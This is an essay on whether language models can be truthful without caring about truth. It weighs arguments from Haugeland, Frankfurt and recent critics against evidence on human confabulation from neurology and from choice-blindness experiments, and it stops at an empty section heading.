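# Human confabulation and the claim that caring about truth makes a speaker truthful

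## The claim that truthfulness requires having something at stake

Confabulation is giving a false or ungrounded account of one's past, condition or reasons, usually in good faith. Doctors know it from patients with brain damage, and psychologists have found milder forms in healthy people. It has lately been used as evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that AI systems are indifferent to truth because nothing matters to them, and that only a speaker with something at stake can be truthful. Human confabulation is a problem for this view because people have a great deal at stake and confabulate anyway. How serious a problem it is depends on what the view claims, and its defenders have meant at least two different things by it.

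These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very large mathematical function that gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first adjust the function until it predicts human writing well, then train it further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or, increasingly, answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation.

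### Haugeland on giving a damn

The view predates language models. In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland published "Understanding Natural Language", a paper about why computers at the time handled ordinary prose so badly. Its best-known line is "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

The programs Haugeland had in mind worked from stored facts and explicit rules, and they failed to understand sentences that a child could. One of his examples is a person who left a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet". Grammar and a dictionary don't determine whether the coat or the tub was wet. A reader can tell from knowing what people do with wet coats, and the next sentence might require almost any other piece of knowledge. Haugeland called this kind of dependence on a larger whole holism, and he identified four varieties. Understanding a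 chess move requires knowing the rules and the earlier moves, understanding a sentence requires common sense, and following a story requires a feel for the situation and where it may be heading. The fourth variety, which he called existential holism, is that some texts make sense only to a reader for whom things matter.

Haugeland argued for this through anecdotes, several of which appear in *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the paper. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it, so she sheepishly let down her jeans, pulled it out and got a round of applause. German has different words for sheepish in the sense of simple, stupid or bashful, and Haugeland thought that a translator could pick the right one only by seeing that the scene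 was embarrassing. He argued that embarrassment makes sense only to a being whose sense of itself matters to it and can be damaged by an awkward moment. A computer has no such sense of itself, so he concluded that it would miss the point. He added that everyday talk is full of cases like this, so engineers cannot put them off as a literary refinement.

The argument has failed as a forecast of what machines would be able to do. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) defends Haugeland but concedes this almost entirely. ChatGPT easily resolves the ambiguity in the raincoat sentence, and the researchers who ran the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of similarly ambiguous sentences, have accepted that language models beat it. Lemelin sees no sign of a principled limit on what models can write.

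Lemelin's defence is that Haugeland's claim was never about output. He thinks that caring transforms the whole capacity for language, so a person reading and a model processing text are doing different things, even if the results are alike. He rejects what he calls the "additive" picture, in which caring is an extra part added to language-processing machinery that people and computers otherwise share. This defence rescues Haugeland's claim, but the drawback is that no performance by a machine could now count against it.

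Haugeland extended the claim from understanding to truth in 2006, when Costas Pagondiotis interviewed him for *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. Pagondiotis asked what it takes for a thought to be about something. Haugeland answered that this is the same question as how anyone can be right or wrong about things, where the things themselves determine which. In science, his example, experiments yield results and theories allow only some of the results one can imagine, so theory and observation can conflict. But a conflict changes nothing unless somebody cares about it. A person who did not give a damn about such conflicts, Haugeland said, "couldn't possibly be a scientist".

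Someone who doesn't care when an observation contradicts a theory is hardly treating the theory as true, because nothing would count for them as getting it wrong. If that is right, minding one's errors is part of believing anything, and a system that minds nothing has no beliefs to report, honestly or otherwise. The argument is weakest on what counts as minding. A program can detect a conflict between a prediction and a result and revise the prediction. Haugeland's reason for thinking this falls short of minding was that people can take responsibility: they can refuse a rule they have been given, or give up a whole way of doing science when it stops working. He was "quite confident" that computational machines could not, but the interview offers little support for this beyond his confidence.

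### Frankfurt on liars and bullshitters

Another line of thought starts from speakers who understand what they are saying. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a best-selling book in 2005, describes speech that is neither honest nor a lie. A liar needs a view about what is true in order to lead the listener away from it, but a bullshitter does not. A student who has not done the reading, for example, may choose her sentences to sound as though she had. Some of them may be true, but their truth plays no part in her choice.

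Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true, so a true statement can be bullshit. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) quotes the phrase that has become the standard definition, "indifference to how things really are". Frankfurt thought the habit of bullshitting more dangerous than lying because the liar still pays attention to the truth.

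Frankfurt and Haugeland describe different conditions, though much of the later writing on AI conflates them. Haugeland's computer doesn't care about anything. Frankfurt's bullshitter cares about many things, such as a grade if she is a student or votes if she is a politician, but not about whether what she says is true. Frankfurt's own examples are therefore enough to show that caring in general doesn't prevent bullshit.

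### The claim applied to language models

"ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), by the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applies Frankfurt's term to language models. They object to the word "hallucination", which engineers and journalists use for a model's false statements. To hallucinate is to misperceive, so the word suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes gets it wrong. On their account, a model always produces a likely continuation of the text, whether the result is true or false. A lawyer had recently filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had made up by the same process it uses to generate real citations.

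*ChatGPT is bullshit* distinguishes two grades of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech without concern for truth, and hard bullshit adds an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. The added condition comes from Frankfurt, who wrote that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". Language Log's blog post about the paper, which has the same title, opens its discussion with that passage.

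The three philosophers argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they must be the ones its design suggests, and its designers built it to write like a human, which means to be convincing. The philosophers acknowledge that a rock is also indifferent to truth and nobody calls it a bullshitter, but they answer that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like assertion. They are more tentative about hard bullshit. They say ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, and so to pass for something with beliefs and an agenda. If a function can count as an intention, they argue, this one is an intention to mislead.

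The argument is weakest where it supposes that the system has intentions. That part depends entirely on a description of the system's design that covers only some of how developers now train models. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that a model will be right more often than chance, because true sentences are somewhat more likely continuations than false ones, and they point out that a good human bullshitter will be too. But when developers reward a model for correct answers, they select for truth on those questions in the same sense in which, according to the paper, they select for seeming human. If selection can give a system the aim of seeming human, it is hard to see why it could not also give it the aim of being right.

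*Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why nothing would matter to such a system. It draws on the enactive school of cognitive science, which treats mind as something that living bodies do to keep themselves going. Its key term is precariousness, which means that the processes that make up a living thing tend towards its falling apart unless the organism as a whole constantly works against this. An animal that stops eating or breathing dies. Because an organism can fail in this way, some events are good for it and others bad, and on the enactive account this is how value arises. People also face a social version of this risk, since what they say can damage their standing or expose them to harm.

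On this account, a language model has no self-sustaining process that its words could protect or endanger. "Nothing is risked by ChatGPT when it is prompted and generates text," Birhane and McGann write. They contrast this with social media users who write "unalive" for "dead" so that automated filters will not hide their posts. These users change their language because the conversation matters to them, and Birhane and McGann doubt that a model would ever do so unprompted. The example illustrates well how having something at stake motivates people to speak, but it has little to do with whether they get their facts right, since people under pressure to keep a conversation going may say true things or false ones.

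Birhane and McGann also refuse to call a model's errors confabulation. They note that people confabulate after certain brain injuries, and that healthy people do it in choice blindness experiments, where participants fail to report that an experimenter has secretly swapped their choice and often give reasons for the option they rejected. In their view, a story a person invents at least helps keep an exchange between people going, while a model only processes its stock of text. They prefer "fabrication", even for accurate output. But in the same passage they say that human confabulation has most of the hallmarks of bullshit, which is a large concession because they think having stakes is what sets people apart.

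Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgment into seven stages, match each with a step in a language model's processing, and find a difference at every stage. Two of these differences concern caring. The first, which they call the motivation fault, is that emotions and goals steer human thought by directing attention, marking what is relevant and determining what would count as success. The paper suggests that these motives often stem from concerns such as fear of death. A model computes probabilities, and further training on human ratings shifts those probabilities without giving it any goals of its own. The second, the value fault, concerns the final stage. People can lose a job or a friendship over a mistaken judgment, which makes them accountable for their conclusions, whereas a model's errors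 have no repercussions for the model.

They call human judgment slow, imperfect and biased, and say it works as well as it does because the world, other people and institutions keep correcting it. That is plausible, but it makes the contribution of caring less clear. If outside correction is what limits human error, motivation may matter mainly by making people respond to it, and training also corrects a model. The comparison is conceptual, so it cannot separate these possibilities. Separating them would require varying what people have at stake and observing how their answers change.

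### Truthfulness and reliability

All of these writers use "truth" and related words loosely, which hides a distinction that matters to the argument. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams gave the most useful account of truthfulness in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He divided it into accuracy, which is taking care to get things right, and sincerity, which is saying what one believes. Williams explained why both matter by imagining an early human community whose members stand in different places and see different things, so each depends on what the others report. The shared information is useful only if people look carefully and then report what they actually believe. Neither is easy. Looking carefully takes effort and some resistance to one's own wishes.

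Accuracy in this sense is something a speaker does, while reliability is the share of a speaker's statements on a given kind of question that are true. Either can exist without the other. A witness who saw a car accident at dusk might think hard about it and honestly report that a green car was blue. This witness is truthful but not very reliable about the colours of cars at dusk. A good railway timetable is highly reliable, but nobody would call it truthful.

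The dispute is almost entirely about whether a language model is more like the timetable or more like a witness. Reliability can be measured by asking questions and counting the true answers. Truthfulness also depends on how the answers came about, and the claim is that they must come from a speaker who cares about truth. This looks strongest for what Williams calls accuracy, since accuracy involves "taking care", which already implies caring. For sincerity, the claim also needs Haugeland's argument that a being that cares about nothing has no beliefs.

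### Two kinds of stake

"Having something at stake" is ambiguous too. Suppose a woman is waiting for the result of a biopsy. She will go without treatment she needs if she wrongly believes the lump is harmless, and she may have an unnecessary operation if she wrongly believes it is malignant. She has a stake in being right, because whatever the truth is, she does better by believing it.

She also desperately wants the lump to be harmless, and believing that it is would let her sleep tonight. She has a stake in the answer, meaning that she stands to gain or lose something depending on which answer is true, which one she believes, or which one others think she believes. If she has told her children that everything is fine, it may also matter to her that they think she believes it.

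The two stakes can conflict. Her stake in being right is a reason to ask how often the laboratory makes mistakes, whether the news is good or bad, while her stake in the answer gives her a motive to ask only if the news is bad. Psychologists call this second kind of thinking motivated reasoning, which means gathering or weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach.

Most writing about caring and AI overlooks the difference between a stake in being right and a stake in a particular answer or in what one is seen to believe. Haugeland's scientist has a stake in being right, but a scientist whose career rests on a theory also has a stake in that theory being right. Haugeland recognized this when he asked, in a passage that Lemelin quotes, who you are, professionally, if your specialty dies. His ideal scientist puts being right first. Frankfurt's student has a strong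 stake in what she is seen to believe and hardly any in being right. The precariousness that Birhane and McGann describe creates both kinds of stake. An animal needs to be right about where the predator is, and a person whose standing depends on the group needs to be careful about disagreeing with it. Having something at stake can therefore make a speaker more truthful or less truthful.

### Two readings of the claim

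The causal reading of this claim is that caring about truth makes speakers accurate. It holds that people check, hesitate and correct themselves because they have something to lose by being wrong, and that a system to which nothing matters will make more errors. This reading can be tested. If it is correct, raising someone's stake in being right should improve their answers, and a speaker with no stakes should do worse than one with many.

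On the constitutive reading, only a being that cares can be truthful, however accurate its statements are. A vending machine that has never failed to deliver has not kept its word, because it never gave its word, and better machinery would not change that. Similarly, someone who holds this reading can grant that a language model makes fewer errors than any human expert and still deny that it is truthful.

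The critics of AI move between the causal and constitutive readings, often within a page. Hicks, Humphries and Slater use the causal reading when they say that, given how language models work, it is unsurprising that the models have trouble with the truth. They also say that a model is bullshitting "even when it's right", which only the constitutive reading supports. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise write that language models lack the machinery that normally makes reliability possible, and later that the condition they warn about "does not depend on error rates". Haugeland's answers to Pagondiotis belong with the constitutive reading, and Lemelin's defence of Haugeland must rest on it too, because Lemelin concedes that the models perform well.

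The slide between the two readings matters because evidence about human error bears on them very differently. Lemelin mentions in passing that people also make reasoning blunders and purvey bullshit. Others have turned that observation into an argument, the parity objection. It holds that humans care but are still unreliable, since they invent reasons, misreport their own choices and believe what suits them, so a lack of caring cannot by itself show that AI systems are untruthful.

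## Confabulation after brain damage

The most extreme cases of people who care about the truth and still say false things come from neurology. *Confabulation* (Moscovitch, 1995) includes part of a 1987 interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with extensive damage to both frontal lobes. The damage followed a brain haemorrhage and an operation near the anterior communicating artery, a short vessel that joins the two arteries feeding the front of the brain.

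HW told the interviewer that he had been married for about four months. He also said he had four children, the eldest aged 32, and laughed, "Not bad for 4 months!" When the interviewer asked how this was possible, he said that he and his wife had adopted them. The interviewer told him that his records showed a marriage of over 30 years, and HW said this did not sound more reasonable. Later he said he had divorced a first wife. When the interviewer pointed out that divorce would be difficult for a Catholic, HW agreed and said the first marriage was invalid.

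Moscovitch calls this "honest lying", because the patient doesn't know that the account is false and has no wish to deceive. Most of the material in the account comes from the patient's own life. HW did have a wife and four grown children, and he once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman because they had been talking about a friend who was one. Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a primary confabulation, HW's honest answer to a simple question. The adoptions were secondary confabulations, which HW probably produced to reconcile that answer with having grown children.

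Some patients act on their confabulations. Schnider (2003) describes a 58-year-old woman, in hospital after an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) burst, who believed she was at home and had to feed her baby, though her child was over 30 years old. A dentist kept leaving the hospital because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic. A man in Berne was sure he was in Bordeaux. He admitted the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

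The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described such false memories in the late nineteenth century, in alcoholic patients with severe memory loss. Doctors have since seen them after strokes, head injuries and tumours. Schnider separates spontaneous confabulations, like those of the mother and the dentist, from provoked ones, which even healthy people produce when pressed for details of something they remember poorly. The two kinds occurred independently among Schnider's patients, so an explanation of one need not explain the other.

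### Gaps, searches and filters

An early theory was that patients invent things to hide the gaps in their memory. On that theory, they say false things because they have a stake in what others think they know. This fits HW's claim that his children were adopted quite well, but it doesn't explain why he first said he had been married for four months.

It also makes a prediction that failed. Schnider's group asked patients questions that nobody could answer from memory, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Confabulators were no more likely than other patients with amnesia to make up an answer. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015) cites similar results for questions like what the patient did on March 13, 1985. Confabulators reply, like anyone else, that they don't know. Moscovitch adds that the most common error in these patients is to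 give no answer.

Moscovitch's own explanation starts with ordinary remembering. Sometimes a cue brings up a memory automatically. When it doesn't, a person has to search, using general knowledge and other memories to find a better cue. Either way, the person then has to check that the memory answers the question and fits with everything else they know. If it doesn't, they search again. Moscovitch calls the deliberate parts of this process strategic retrieval and thinks confabulators have lost much of it. They stay silent when a question brings up no memory and they don't start a search. They confabulate when the wrong memory comes up and they say it without checking. If "four months" came to a healthy man's mind, he would remember his children and reject the answer.

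The tests of planning and self-control usually used to detect frontal damage mainly pick up damage to the sides of the frontal lobes, as Moscovitch noted, whereas confabulation usually goes with damage to the underside and middle. This weakens Schnider's later objection that confabulators do no worse on these tests than other amnesic patients.

Schnider's rival theory is that the brain normally suppresses memories irrelevant to the present, and that spontaneous confabulators have lost this filter. He tested it with a long series of pictures, some of which appeared more than once. In the first run, people had to pick out the repeats, which they could do by noticing which pictures looked familiar. An hour later they saw the same pictures in a different order and had to pick out only those repeated within the second run. Every picture was now familiar, so they had to judge whether they had already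 seen it in this run or only in the first. False alarms rose more in every spontaneous confabulator than in any healthy person or any amnesic patient who didn't confabulate.

In a version with four runs, confabulators recognized true repeats about as well as the other amnesic patients, which suggests that they stored new information no worse. But their false alarms rose steeply from run to run, as they kept mistaking pictures from earlier runs for repeats within the current one.

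Recordings of electrical activity in healthy brains added timing to the theory. When people correctly rejected a picture from the earlier run, their brain activity changed 220 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The activity associated with learning and recognition came later, at 400 to 480 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain sorts a memory as relevant or irrelevant to the present before the person recognizes what it is a memory of. This would explain why confabulators are so certain, since an irrelevant memory would already feel like the present by the time they recognized it.

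Mixing up two runs of pictures is very different from preparing food for a baby who grew up decades ago. The best evidence that the same fault causes both is a five-year follow-up of eight spontaneous confabulators. Seven stopped confabulating, and only those seven returned to normal on the second run. No other test of memory or planning tracked their recovery as closely. But the task did not predict provoked confabulation, so Moscovitch's account may still explain that kind better. The psychologist Asaf Gilboa has developed that account by focusing on how people check the content of a memory. Scientific American's *Is Your Brain Lying to You?* reports a 2011 study in which Schnider found that checking content and checking relevance to the present involve different brain activity. Several different faults in the memory system may each cause confabulation.

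### Denied paralysis and divided brains

Neurologists first used the word "confabulation" for false memories. The philosopher William Hirstein (2009) recounts that they later extended it to patients with no obvious memory disorder, including people who deny that they are paralysed, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2025) describes patients paralysed on one side who say they can raise the affected arm, walk or climb stairs. Many keep saying so after trying and failing, or claim to have moved the arm when it lay still. The condition affects 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke, according to *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026).

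Wishful thinking is a natural explanation for anosognosia, but it doesn't easily explain why one side of the brain is usually the damaged one. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* (2026) reports that the French neurologist Joseph Babinski, who named the condition, noticed that some of his patients had for years been terrified of the paralysis they now ignored. In the 1950s Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn proposed that denial was a defence against distress. They asked relatives what the patients had been like before, and *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* summarizes their finding that those who denied their paralysis had more often coped with trouble by denying it. However, seeing the patients deny their paralysis may have influenced the relatives' answers. Anosognosia also mostly follows damage to the right side of the brain, which paralyses the left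 side of the body, even though losing the use of the right arm is at least as frightening. Left-sided brain damage often impairs speech, which makes denial harder to detect, but that may not account for the whole difference.

The main alternative explanation is that a stroke destroys the brain's ability to compare the movement a person intends with the movement that occurs. A patient who can still form the intention to lift an arm may then have no signal that it failed to move. On this account, Babinski's patients lacked the information that would have made them afraid, rather than having talked themselves out of their fear.

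Split-brain patients lack information for another reason, which is that surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known experiment on them, from the work of the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. Researchers showed a chicken claw only to the patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene only to his right. The patient then had to choose matching cards. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, picked a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel, which goes with snow.

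The experimenter asked him why. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had received no information about the snow. He began, "Oh, that's simple," and said that the claw went with the chicken. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* reports that he then said the shovel was for cleaning the chicken coop, and notes that he could have said "I don't know". Cleaning the coop is a sensible guess about why someone might pick a shovel, but he was mistaken to offer it as his own reason.

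Researchers have since questioned how completely the operation divides a person. *Split-Brain* (2020), a review by a large group of specialists, concludes that the surgery badly disrupts the integration of perception and attention, but that control over action seems to remain largely unified. It does not settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* (2024) adds that patients develop other ways of sharing information between the hemispheres in the years after surgery, so researchers cannot assume that what one hemisphere receives is always unavailable to the other. These findings do little to undermine the shovel story, which depends only on the man being unable to report the snow scene and confidently giving another reason. But one man's remark doesn't show how often such patients confabulate.

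### Hirstein's two stages

HW, the stroke patients and the man with the shovel have very different injuries, but Hirstein, in *Brain Fiction* (2005), tries to explain them all together. He argues that the human brain constantly produces possible answers, explanations and memories, and that a separate process checks them and holds back the bad ones. On his account, confabulation takes two errors. First, damage to some source of knowledge, such as memory or awareness of the body, leads the patient to produce a false answer. Then the patient fails to notice that the answer is groundless, and says it. Langdon, in *Confabulation and delusion*, stresses that on Hirstein's view the second error is common to all forms of confabulation. Hirstein locates the checking process largely in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, which is also where Schnider places his filter.

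The theory explains why many people with severe amnesia don't confabulate, because they have the first problem but not the second. It also predicts that failed checking alone should be harmless as long as the first answers are good. Metapsychology's *Brain Fiction*, a critical review of the book, objects that Hirstein has "a stage too many", since some confabulations don't require an implausible first answer. The shovel explanation supports this objection, because anyone might come up with it when given a chicken claw and a shovel. If people's first thoughts are often wrong, losing the check could be enough to cause confabulation.

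The split-brain case is also hard to explain with the second stage of Hirstein's theory. The operation had not damaged the man's orbitofrontal cortex, and his answer was consistent with everything his left hemisphere had received. To reject it, he would have had to notice that he had no memory of choosing the shovel for that reason, which is a much subtler check than noticing that a man married for four months is unlikely to have a 32-year-old son. Hirstein's "checking" covers both, but it isn't obvious that one process does both.

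The reviewer also wonders whether other people's reactions could replace the missing check, but notes that in some cases they seem only to prompt new stories. In his interview, HW answered each objection with a story about another wife or another adoption. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that the world and other people correct human judgment, but this requires a person who can use a correction as well as hear it.

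### Do patients confabulate what they wish were true?

The psychologist Oliver Turnbull and his collaborators have argued that many confabulations are wishful. *A positive emotional bias in confabulatory false beliefs about place* (Berry, Roberts and colleagues, 2004) reported that patients' mistakes about where they are tend to be pleasant. In *Confabulation: developing the emotion dysregulation hypothesis* (2017), Turnbull and Christian Salas proposed that the pleasant content may help patients manage their feelings. They think neither amnesia nor poor self-control can be the sole cause.

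These patients are in hospital, and almost anywhere else they might believe they are would be more pleasant. Their false beliefs about place could therefore be positive on average even if wishes played no part in forming them.

Fotopoulou (2005), in her doctoral thesis *Confabulation: Constructing Motivated Memories*, tested the idea in more detail. She collected 20 confabulations from each of ten patients. Two students who did not know her hypothesis rated whether each one made the patient look better or worse than the truth did, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). One patient, at the hospital for his own appointment, said he had come to help his sick sister, which scored 5. For comparison, ten healthy people and three amnesic patients who didn't confabulate made up false memories about themselves.

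Of the 200 confabulations, 113 counted as positive and 65 as neutral or negative, and the judges could not rate the other 22. Positive ones outnumbered the rest by more than chance would explain, which was not true of either comparison group. But the patients' average rating was 4.8, against 4.6 for the healthy people and 4.4 for the amnesic patients, and these differences were small enough to be chance. The average ratings differed significantly only when she separated the patients by type of damage:

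| Group | People | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulators with damage on both sides | 4 | 5.4 |
| Confabulators with Korsakoff's syndrome | 3 | 5.1 |
| Confabulators with damage on one side | 3 | 3.8 |
| Amnesic patients who did not confabulate | 3 | 4.4 |
| Healthy people | 10 | 4.6 |

The seven patients in the first two rows scored significantly higher than the comparison groups, but being in hospital could still explain the difference. A man who has just had a stroke will usually seem better off in a memory from ten years ago, whether or not he wishes he were back there. The amnesic patients are the right comparison, but there were only three of them.

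Another experiment in the thesis largely avoids this problem. Fotopoulou had patients recall stories with different emotional content, and varied whether each story was about the patient or someone else. The confabulators distorted the stories in self-serving ways, and neither amnesia nor poor planning explained this. Since Fotopoulou had chosen the stories, the patients' sad circumstances could not have produced this pattern by themselves. This is the best evidence that wishes have some influence on confabulation.

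Wishes don't fully explain confabulations, because some are horrible. One of Fotopoulou's patients, who had dreamt about rats the previous week, insisted that rats had been in her room the day before. Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman (2010), in *Confabulations are emotionally charged, but not always for the best*, compared true and false memories in 24 patients with memory disorders. The false memories more often had emotional content, but it could be pleasant or unpleasant. The emotional content of both true and false memories also tended to match the patient's current mood, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to cheer oneself up.

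Schnider's group tested whether pleasantness affects the filter itself. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) gave 19 healthy people the repeated-picture task with pleasant and neutral photographs. The electrical signal of filtering was equally strong for both. Liverani and colleagues add that patients who act on their confabulations mostly carry on old habits, such as business meetings and family duties, with no obvious bias towards the pleasant. The experiment is less conclusive than its title suggests, because it did not test the effect of desire. People have little reason to wish that a pleasant landscape had appeared in the second run.

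In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013), Schnider allows that motives may explain what patients' false ideas are about, and perhaps why patients readily talk about them, while a broken filter explains why they take the ideas for reality. That division fits the evidence reasonably well. Fotopoulou reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks that frontal damage releases emotional associations that the brain would normally hold in check. If so, a patient's stake in the answer can shape a confabulation, but the patient will believe it only if the brain's checking is also faulty. How wishes distort belief in people without brain damage is a separate question.

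### Caring without a working check

Some of these patients do seem to have stopped caring about truth. HW laughed when the interviewer caught him in a contradiction. Moscovitch reports that patients typically either cling to a false story or drop it, with equal apathy, and he doubts that people so indifferent are defending themselves against anxiety. Zannino, Barban and colleagues (2008), in *Do confabulators really try to remember when they confabulate?*, describe a patient who also had difficulty with verbal tasks that didn't involve memory. They concluded that the patient had a compulsion to answer and could not select the kind of thinking a question called for. Such answers are quite close to what Frankfurt calls bullshit, except that the patient lacks the bullshitter's purposes.

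Indifference is a poor description of the others. Moscovitch himself notes that the apathy disappears when a patient has a plan to carry out. One of Fotopoulou's patients, David, was worried because he hadn't heard from his mother, so he slipped away from his sister to check on her. The strangers who opened the door told him, as they had several times before, that they had bought the house 15 years earlier, when his parents died. He was upset and didn't believe them.

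David had a strong stake in being right about whether his mother was alive. So did the woman who thought she had a baby to feed, since a mistake could have been terrible for a real baby. Her worry even responded to evidence. Schnider says it was easier for her to accept that the baby had already eaten than that the baby was over 30. She attended to the facts that would matter if she had a baby to feed, but she could not question whether she had one.

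If Schnider is right about the timing, trying harder would not have helped her much. People are careful about things they have reason to doubt, and her filter had failed before she could doubt anything. Schnider did not vary what patients stood to gain by being right, so his experiments can't rule out that a larger stake would have helped. But the amnesic patients who didn't confabulate presumably cared no more about truth than she did, and they differed from the confabulating patients on the tests because their filter worked.

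Someone who follows Haugeland could object that the man in Berne fails at caring. He saw that the view conflicted with his belief, but the conflict changed nothing, which is how Haugeland described a person who doesn't give a damn. The anatomy gives this objection some support. In monkeys, the region that was damaged in Schnider's patients contains cells that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and monkeys that have lost this region keep responding to signals that no longer bring a reward. Schnider suggests that keeping thought in touch with reality may be a function of the brain's reward system. Perhaps registering that an expectation has failed is the most basic form of caring, and the patients have lost that ability.

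This preserves the link between caring and accuracy by redefining "caring" as a process that takes about a quarter of a second and operates before awareness. The philosophers had in mind a being with a life and a reputation to lose. The man in Berne still had both, and he was anxious enough about his reputation to insist that he wasn't crazy.

So a person can care about truth, in the sense that Haugeland and Birhane and McGann need, and still lack the check. That refutes the simplest version of the causal reading, on which caring is enough to make a speaker accurate. It does much less damage to the constitutive reading, whose defenders can say that David is sincere but severely impaired, and that they never claimed sincere people would be right. Defenders of the causal reading can fairly reply that caring makes a great deal of difference when the check works, as wanting to stop does when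 a car's brakes work. To answer them, the parity objection needs evidence from people with intact brains.

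## Giving reasons for choices one did not make

Healthy people also give false reasons for what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the classic evidence. In what was presented as a consumer survey, the two psychologists laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

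Nisbett and Wilson came across this by accident, after failing to influence shoppers' choices with smells. Their planned experiments gave similar results. In one, students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share who gave the linked answer, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide".

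People also made the opposite mistake. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Those who read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib found the passage just as moving, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the effect.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their choices from general ideas about why people do things, rather than observing those causes. People's inferences are right when the real cause is also plausible. The best support for this came from outsiders who had only read descriptions of the experiments. Their guesses about what would influence people closely matched what the participants reported, including the mistakes. On this view, people explain their choices in roughly the way the split-brain patient explained choosing the shovel.

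### What the stockings don't prove

The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that position was correlated with choice but may not have caused it. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested, similarly, that people carry over the habit of shopping around before they choose. If so, the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them were arguably right. Any who cited a difference in quality were still wrong, because there wasn't one.

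Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their results could reflect demand characteristics, which are cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this, acknowledging that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a student asked whether a passage contributed to a story may feel they should say yes.

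*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reappraisal, objects that the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and settled on the last one without knowing what made it appealing. The distinction is sound, but it defends only part of self-knowledge. Someone who asks for reasons usually wants to know what made the difference.

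The evidence is also limited because it is statistical. It shows that position, or something connected with it, influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper gave a false reason. Cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden set out to fix this. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no active research programme was continuing its experiments. They proposed choice blindness as the remedy.

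### One trial of the face experiment

The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one she finds more attractive. She doesn't know that each photograph hides a second card showing the other face. The experimenter lays the pictures down and slides her the card hidden behind her choice, using his sleeve to cover the photograph she chose. She picks up the card, which shows the face she rejected, and he asks why she chose it.

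Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of faces each and swapped the faces in three of the pairs. Participants objected at once to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Including people who said later that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited viewing time did somewhat better than those given two or five seconds, but even with dissimilar faces they reported no more than 27% of swaps at once.

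Some of the reasons participants gave could only be about the face they had not chosen. For example, one participant who had chosen a blonde woman claimed to have liked her dark hair. These are clear cases of an individual giving a false reason, which the stockings study could not provide. Other reasons could only be about the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman on the card looked solemn. Many reasons fit either face. Raters who didn't know which faces had been swapped found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not there had been a swap.

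A radical interpretation of this last result, which Johansson and colleagues mention, is that people may also make up their reasons for ordinary choices. The ratings can't establish this, because true and invented explanations may sound alike.

### Jam, pensions and witnesses

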